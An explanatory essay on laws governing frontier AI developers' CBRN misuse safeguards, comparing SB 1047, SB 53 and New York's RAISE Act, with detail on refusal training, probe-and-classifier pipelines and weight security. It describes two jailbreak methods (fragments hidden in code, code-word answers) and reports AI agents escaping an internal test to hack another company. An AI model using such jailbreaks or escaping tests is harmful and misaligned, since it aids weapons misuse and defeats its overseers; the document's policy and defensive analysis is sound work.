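# Laws requiring frontier AI developers to guard against mass-casualty misuse: what they demand and whether they change incentives

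## Why would developers need a law to guard against mass-casualty misuse?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model that can help a laboratory design a drug may also help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and several governments now have rules about that danger. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All four work mostly by making developers write, publish and follow their own safety plans.

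Companies in most industries protect their customers because unprotected customers leave. The case for these laws starts from the claim that this incentive fails for mass-casualty misuse, since most of the people a biological attack would kill are not the model's paying customers. How far the claim holds depends on what the protection is and what it costs.

### One request, from prompt to blocked answer

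Misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model to cause harm. Suppose someone with a grievance and an undergraduate science degree asks a chatbot for help producing a dangerous pathogen. The first obstacle is the model's training, since developers train their models to refuse such requests and a direct question is normally refused. Refusals can also depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

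So the person tries a jailbreak, a way of wording the request that gets round the training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds that worked against Anthropic's earlier defences. In one, the attacker scatters fragments of the question through harmless-looking computer code and tells the model to reassemble them. In the other, the attacker has the model answer in code words, so chemical reagents appear as "food flavorings". Suppose one of these succeeds and the model begins to answer.

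The second layer consists of classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that score the conversation for danger. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a probe, a very small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already done most of the work. If the probe's score passes a set level, as happened for about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial, the exchange goes to a larger classifier that scores the question and answer together. This makes it easier to catch code words that are introduced in the question and look innocent in the answer alone. The system then averages the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and cuts the answer off if the result is too high.

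What the person sees next depends on the product. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The user still gets a reply, but from a model less able to help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated detection and human review that can later lead to a suspended account or, in egregious cases, a report to the police.

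None of this would hinder a thief who had copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief could run the model without any classifiers. Protecting the weights is therefore also a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls for this purpose, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The limit makes it hard to copy out such a large file unnoticed.

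### What a safety framework does

A safety framework is a developer's own document that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. An earlier version set the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use one. Anthropic tests each new model for that ability before release. A model that has it must get stricter protections, called the ASL-3 standard in that version, against both misuse and theft of its weights.

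Test results are not always conclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter standard because it could not rule that out. It kept the option of loosening the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. By September 2026 the policy had finer levels. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It therefore gave Fable 5.1, the version for general sale, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

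OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI strengthened its protections in response. Both companies write their own thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results.

### Why buyers do not pay for it

Economists call a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it a negative externality. Pollution is the standard example, and an AI-assisted attack is another, because the developer and its customers share the benefits of the model while the harm falls on whoever is near the attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose good safeguards would add $50 million to the $1 billion a year that a developer spends running its models, and would cut the yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguards would prevent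 an expected $100 million of damage a year, twice what they cost. But if the developer expects to bear only 5% of the damage, its own expected saving is $5 million a year, so a developer considering only its own interests would leave the safeguards out.

Competition further weakens developers' incentive to guard against misuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some other companies have adopted classifiers but not all have, and that nothing requires a company to keep them. He fears a "prisoner's dilemma" in which companies cut their costs by removing the classifiers. One company's classifiers also do less good if a rival has none, since an attacker can use the rival's model instead.

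Amodei calls the problem both a prisoner's dilemma and an externality, which have different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by dropping a precaution whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all kept it. Developers then have a reason to agree on a common standard, and Amodei thinks voluntary industry standards may help. When the loss falls on outsiders, developers may be content without safeguards, and no agreement will form. A biological attack involves both problems, because it would harm the whole industry through public anger and hasty regulation, and would harm its victims far more. Only the harm to the industry gives developers a reason to bargain with one another, which is why Amodei concludes that defence may ultimately require government action. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a law that made rivals pay for classifiers would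 cost Anthropic little beyond what it already spends.

The argument also depends on the danger being real. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to bioweapons. The objection he takes most seriously is that people disturbed enough to want such an attack may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, or may find disease an unappealing weapon. He considers this weak protection because the motive needs to arise only once. There is very little evidence to settle this disagreement, and a reader who accepts the objection will think the externality smaller, though not zero.

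### What the safeguards cost

Computing is the easiest cost to measure, and it has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. A year later, Amodei said that classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some Anthropic models for users, and that they cut into the company's margins.

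That same month Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the figure at roughly 1% for the new two-stage system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Both numbers can be right, because Amodei was speaking of only some models, and a classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a large, expensive model than a small one. In the invented example above, a fall from 5% to 1% would cut the bill to $10 million, still twice what the developer expects to save.

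Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, taking the computing cost of the older one as 100:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier scoring question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
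| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The design that needed the least compute also resisted attack best, but the evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The final figure rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the designs did not all guard the same model. Anthropic's headline figure of an 87% drop in refusals compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original study. The refusal column shows a drop of only about a third from the older design in this comparison.

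Google DeepMind independently reached a similar result. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of serving it. Their best probes performed as well as such checks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes into its Gemini products. But they tested requests for help with cyberattacks, not biology, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

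The computing cost of safeguards is falling every year, which would weaken the economic case for a law if it were the only cost. The larger cost now seems to come from turning away honest customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes one underlying model sold under two names, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users. For Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, so it diverted most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. It said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any diversion, a figure that also covers diversions for cybersecurity and suspected copying of the model.

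In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Fable 5 still would not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic was withholding a valuable product from those buyers, because its own specialists had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The precautions also burdened business customers, since Anthropic began keeping all their traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for new attacks. A developer that skipped these precautions would gain far more than 1% of its computing bill, because it could sell to drug companies.

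### Where some demand exists

Anthropic installed its bioweapons classifiers in mid-2025, before any of the state laws took effect, so it had some reason other than legal duty.

Developers have some commercial reasons to guard against misuse without a law. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of the public wants a model that strangers cannot trick, so it benefits from training that resists jailbreaks. Developers also use some of the same safeguards to protect themselves. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, screen for weapons questions and also for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. But the bank gains very little from a filter on virology, and the customers who care about virology want the filter narrower. Anthropic has planned a programme that gives selected researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed.

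The argument about insurers and investors is mostly theoretical. An insurer that covered a developer against claims from an attack would have good reason to inspect its safeguards. But the insurer's losses would stop at the policy limit, and with no history of such attacks to base a price on, it may prefer to exclude the risk. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake. They also see the cost of classifiers in every set of accounts, while an attack will probably not happen in any given year.

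Staff and founders probably matter more, at least in some companies. Amodei gives no commercial reason for Anthropic's classifiers; he says the company feels that using them is the right thing to do. Employees who agree can press for them or leave. This protects the public only at companies whose leaders hold that view, and only for as long as they do.

Fear of being linked to an attack is probably a developer's strongest private motive for preventing misuse. A developer whose model had helped to kill thousands of people would face lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps closure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a near-total block on biology, it cited the potentially catastrophic consequences of misuse. But this fear motivates a developer only if someone could establish the link. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts whose work could have supported biological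 weapons. It had found about 35 research efforts of concern in 30 days of activity and could not be certain whether any of the people involved intended harm, according to the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). An outside investigator would struggle to tell if the company holding the records could not. A developer that kept no records would be even harder to blame, so the same fear can also give a company a reason not to look for misuse.

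Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that those blocks were voluntary and that no legal guardrails backed them. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it holds developers to plans they write themselves. Private motives to guard against misuse are weakest in the kind of company that worries Amodei, one that is under pressure to cut costs and whose leaders think the danger is imaginary. Few customers would refuse to buy from such a company in order to protect strangers, so lawmakers have tried to use a legal duty instead, though it is an open question whether that can replace pressure from customers.

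## Why did lawmakers choose disclosure over a duty to prevent harm?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, then replaced it the following March. Both states ended up with disclosure laws, which require developers to publish information but otherwise leave their conduct free, except that large developers must follow the safety plans they publish. The main argument for this approach is that regulators know too little to set standards. That argument was made most fully almost nine months after Newsom's veto, so it explains the design of the later laws better than it explains the veto.

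### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training, developers would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether they were following it. From January 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with redactions.

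Above all, the developer had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer that fully followed its protocol could therefore still break the law if the protocol was poor.

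Californians already owe one another a general duty of ordinary care under the civil code, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, but that duty mostly matters once someone has been injured and sues. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a court order before anyone was hurt. Penalties for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, plus damages. With $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

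### Why Newsom vetoed it

Before the final vote, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it on 15 August 2024 in response to industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress still opposed it, while Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported it. Nancy Pelosi was among those who urged Newsom not to sign it, according to Fortune (2024).

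In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Yet he wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

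Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not clearly favor disclosure. His objection about size applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found the message hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill mainly made companies create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. That description omits the bill's duty of care and its ban on release, which a company could not satisfy by writing a document.

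Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave a simpler explanation to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. He said that few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and that a veto may have looked safer with so many companies calling the bill dangerous. This is a guess about motive, but it is consistent with the veto message, which endorsed most of the bill's aims.

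### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on how California should govern frontier AI. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It starts from an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific review of AI safety. Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them no time to respond.

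Experts looking at the same data on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control disagreed about whether large-scale harm was months or decades away. Tests of what models could do were ad hoc, and no common standard existed for measuring how much a model adds to a person's own abilities. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended policies that produce evidence: publishing safety practices and test results, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and setting up a system to report harms after release. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should draw on what they know and have someone independent check it.

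The working group argued for checking companies' claims by pointing to tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on their products, and oil companies, which publicly misrepresented the climate risks described in their internal documents. It said AI companies need not share those motives, but the comparison shows why it proposed more than company disclosures. California adopted the disclosure half of "trust but verify" much more fully than the verification half, since SB 53 does not require developers to hire auditors.

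### How the duties disappeared

Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the working group's recommendations. His July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill would create "a level playing field" by writing into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. This directly addresses the prisoner's dilemma that worries Amodei, because a rival could no longer quietly abandon its promises. It does less about the externality, because each company still decides how much to promise.

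Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it, at the expense of safety and liability provisions. Wiener's July version sent reports of dangerous incidents to the attorney general, who can sue, while the final law sends them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 also lacks the shutdown duty and yearly audits in SB 1047, but the simpler explanation for this is that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, rather than lobbying over SB 53 itself. That veto was the industry's largest success, and Wiener drafted SB 53 with it in mind.

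New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost some of its duties in stages. An early State Senate print required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who report dangers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 did neither. It also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for an attack by someone else. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the attacker's conduct had to be a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities.

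The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still imposed a duty to prevent harm. It required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and forbade them to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a CBRN weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

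The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban as a key difference from SB 53, under the heading "strict liability." The label is misleading because strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was, whereas the New York ban applied only if the risk was unreasonable.

Neither clause is in the final law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the whole earlier article with a new one, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The phrase "due care" remains only in the opening findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking it. The new article bars large developers from deploying frontier models only if they have failed to file a disclosure statement or to pay their share of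 the regulator's costs.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE, early print | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, final 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care | Appropriate safeguards | Appropriate safeguards | None |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

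According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, much of the replacement text copies California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the final law also dropped the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests. New York's definition of a dangerous model is now easier to meet than it was in June 2025, but a developer whose model meets it has fewer obligations.

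### The case for disclosure first

To enforce a duty of care, a court has to decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. In 2025 it would have had little to compare them with, because developers did not describe their tests in a common form and there was no agreed way to measure how much a model helps a novice make a weapon. A judge would probably have relied on industry custom, which disclosure laws make public. Published plans could later help a court or a legislature decide what reasonable care means.

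The technology also changed quickly after the veto. SB 1047 identified dangerous models by the computing used to train them. Within months, as Bommasani and colleagues note, developers were getting large gains by using more computing when a model answers questions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a given level of performance needed less computing than before. Early rules can also be hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, where early design decisions persisted after the risks had become clear. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose authors include two members of the California working group, also argues that early rules can entrench ineffective policies.

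Opponents of SB 1047 also worried about its effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The bill's duties extended to modified copies, unless the modification used more than a set amount of computing. A company cannot recall weights it has published, so it would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with them. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter celebrating the veto, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. A disclosure law places a much lighter burden on developers of open models, because each developer answers for its own plan and statements.

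Politics also favored disclosure. SB 1047 never became law, so it protected no one. SB 53 required measures that many companies had already promised, which made it hard for them to call it ruinous.

### The case for a duty of care

Publishing a weak plan protects nobody. Suppose a developer publishes a framework that commits it to checking biology requests with a cheap filter and reviewing the results once a year. If it does both, a law that enforces only the developer's own commitments requires nothing more. The companies with the least private incentive to guard against misuse are also the most likely to write such a plan. A duty of care would reach them, because a court could compare their filter with what other developers use.

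Rapid technical change is a good reason not to write a particular classifier or test into a statute, but it does not count against every kind of binding rule. A duty of reasonable care is not tied to a particular technology, so it demands more as better safeguards appear. That flexibility also creates uncertainty, because a developer cannot be sure beforehand what a court will accept. The two sides seem to me to disagree more about this tradeoff than about the speed of progress.

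The evidence was also stronger than the evidence-first argument implies. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They reported that the evidence on CBRN risk had grown between their March draft and June text. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and the company said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Much of this evidence came from companies' own reports, which supports disclosure as a way of learning. But what lawmakers learn is useful only if they act on it, and neither state has yet used it to impose a duty to prevent harm.

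### Wiener's view in 2026

By September 2026 Wiener thought the trade had been a mistake. That summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener said (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

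The text of SB 1047 partly supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The agents' conduct clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is arguable. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the hack. The agents escaped during a test, and the bill's ban on dangerous uses exempted reasonable evaluation, so prevention would have depended on the duty of reasonable care and on the auditors. The incident also involved a loss of control, so it is weak evidence of how well either bill would have stopped a customer from building a weapon.

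Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim, and in 2024 he had defended SB 1047 as "light-touch", which seems at odds with the idea that its loss was so damaging. Others have moved closer to his position, though. Pho reports that OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the earlier bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

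## What does California's SB 53 require?

SB 53, the law that Wiener accepted in place of SB 1047, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Nearly every duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns a document. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of some risks, and report a narrow class of incidents.

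Larch is a hypothetical company with revenue of $2 billion a year. It trains a general-purpose model, and its testers find that the model gives real help with a pathogen. Someone with basic laboratory training can describe a failed step to the model and learn what went wrong.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations at first and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would count. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it has duties before the model exists.

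To be a "large frontier developer", a company must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent has enough revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

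| Duty under SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Other frontier developer | Developer with no model above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Yes, with risk summaries | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
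| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refrain from punishing protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No | No |

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, with revenue of $400 million for example, would break the law by hiding a critical safety incident, but the attorney general would need another statute to fine it.

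SB 53 requires nothing of developers whose models stay below the computing threshold, however dangerous those models are. A rival that gave its model the same ability with pathogens using 9 × 10^25 operations could release it without a framework, a report or a filter. The legislature acknowledged this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

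Some of the best-known open-weight models probably fall into the gap. One is DeepSeek's R1, which the Assembly committee's analysis lists as a modern frontier model alongside OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research group LawAI, counts only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold by late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large developer. Others may have crossed it without publishing their figures. Developers don't have to state in their transparency reports how much computing went into a model, so outsiders cannot always tell who has to comply.

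SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification, so publishing the weights requires the same report as selling access. Someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model would not count as a frontier developer, because doing so takes far less than the 10^26 operations that a frontier developer must itself have used or intend to use.

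The state can change these definitions only by passing another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change them. Earlier drafts let the attorney general change them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing the law.

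### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
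- evade the control of its developer or user.

Larch's pathogen problem comes under the weapons clause, but many other kinds of deliberate misuse do not come under any clause. If a criminal directs a model step by step in an attack that shuts down hospitals, the cyberattack clause does not apply because a human is overseeing the model's conduct. LawAI points out that the size of the attack makes no difference. It also notes that the phrase "single incident" could exclude hundreds of deaths that a model contributed to at different times and places.

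The statute's definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The most important exclusion for biology is information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Larch might argue that its model only repeats published papers. That argument would be strong if the model described a method in general terms, but much weaker if it gave advice fitted to one person's mistakes, which no paper contains. The statute does not define "expert-level", so a court would have to decide how much help qualifies.

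### What the framework must contain

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
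3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
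9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each subject on the list. According to the Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Larch could therefore address all ten subjects with either of two very different frameworks. One could set the biological threshold at the ability to give meaningful help to a person with basic training, and promise to install classifiers and have outsiders attack them before release. The other could set the threshold at the ability to replace a whole team of specialists. Larch's new model would fall short of that threshold, so the framework would call for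 no safeguards.

The attorney general would have some grounds to object to the weaker one. The thresholds must serve to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and a threshold that no model could reach arguably does not do that. But a high threshold that some future model might reach would be hard to challenge this way.

Once Larch publishes its framework, it has to follow it. If it promises outside testing before every release and skips a test to meet a launch date, it breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. A company that promised no outside testing could legally skip the same test, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less.

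Larch must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification, which no official has to approve. Larch could therefore weaken its biological safeguards, release the model the next day and justify the change weeks later. The report it must publish at release would probably reveal the change sooner, because that report describes what Larch did under its framework.

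### Before release: summaries for the state

Developers often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before selling it. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

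If Larch's engineers use the model for four months before release, Larch would send at least one summary on the default schedule. The summary would cover the pathogen finding only to the extent that it creates a risk from internal use, such as an employee misusing the model, and would not cover the danger from customers.

The public cannot see these documents. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. Earlier drafts would have made internal-use assessments public, according to the committee's list of late amendments. The act does not expressly let the office demand the full assessment behind a summary or order a developer to change anything in response.

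### At release: the transparency report

When a frontier developer deploys a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report no later than the moment of release. Giving the model to outsiders mainly to test it does not count as deployment. Every frontier developer has to state:

- its website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages and kinds of output the model supports;
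- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put these summaries in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

Larch would have to disclose in its report, in summary, that its tests found the model gave real help with a pathogen. It could report that no outside evaluator took part. The statute does not require Larch to report how many attacks got past the classifier or to estimate the remaining danger. It also does not make release depend on the test results. If Larch's framework allows it, the company can report the finding and start selling the model on the same day, with no period for the state to review the report first.

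Larch may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It would have good reason to leave out the pathogen's name and the details of the test, since these could help an attacker. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years, though the act does not require it to show that version to anyone.

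The ban on misleading statements has more force. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so it seems to cover advertisements and interviews too. Larch would break the law if it told customers that its model could not help with weapons after its own tests had shown otherwise. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also lets a company that tests poorly truthfully report that it found nothing.

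### After release: critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. By the state's account, which Pho reported, the hack of Hugging Face met none of the term's four clauses:

| Clause | What has to happen | Must someone already have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results | Yes |
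| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception | Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

The committee's analysis records that late amendments narrowed some of these categories to events that cause harm. This greatly reduces the misuse that developers must report. Suppose a Larch customer gets past the classifier, receives three weeks of useful advice on growing the pathogen, and loses the account when a reviewer notices. Because nobody is hurt, Larch does not have to report it. Larch also has no duty to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights and does nothing with them for a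 year. The deception clause does not cover either case, because it concerns the model's conduct towards its developer and not a customer's plans.

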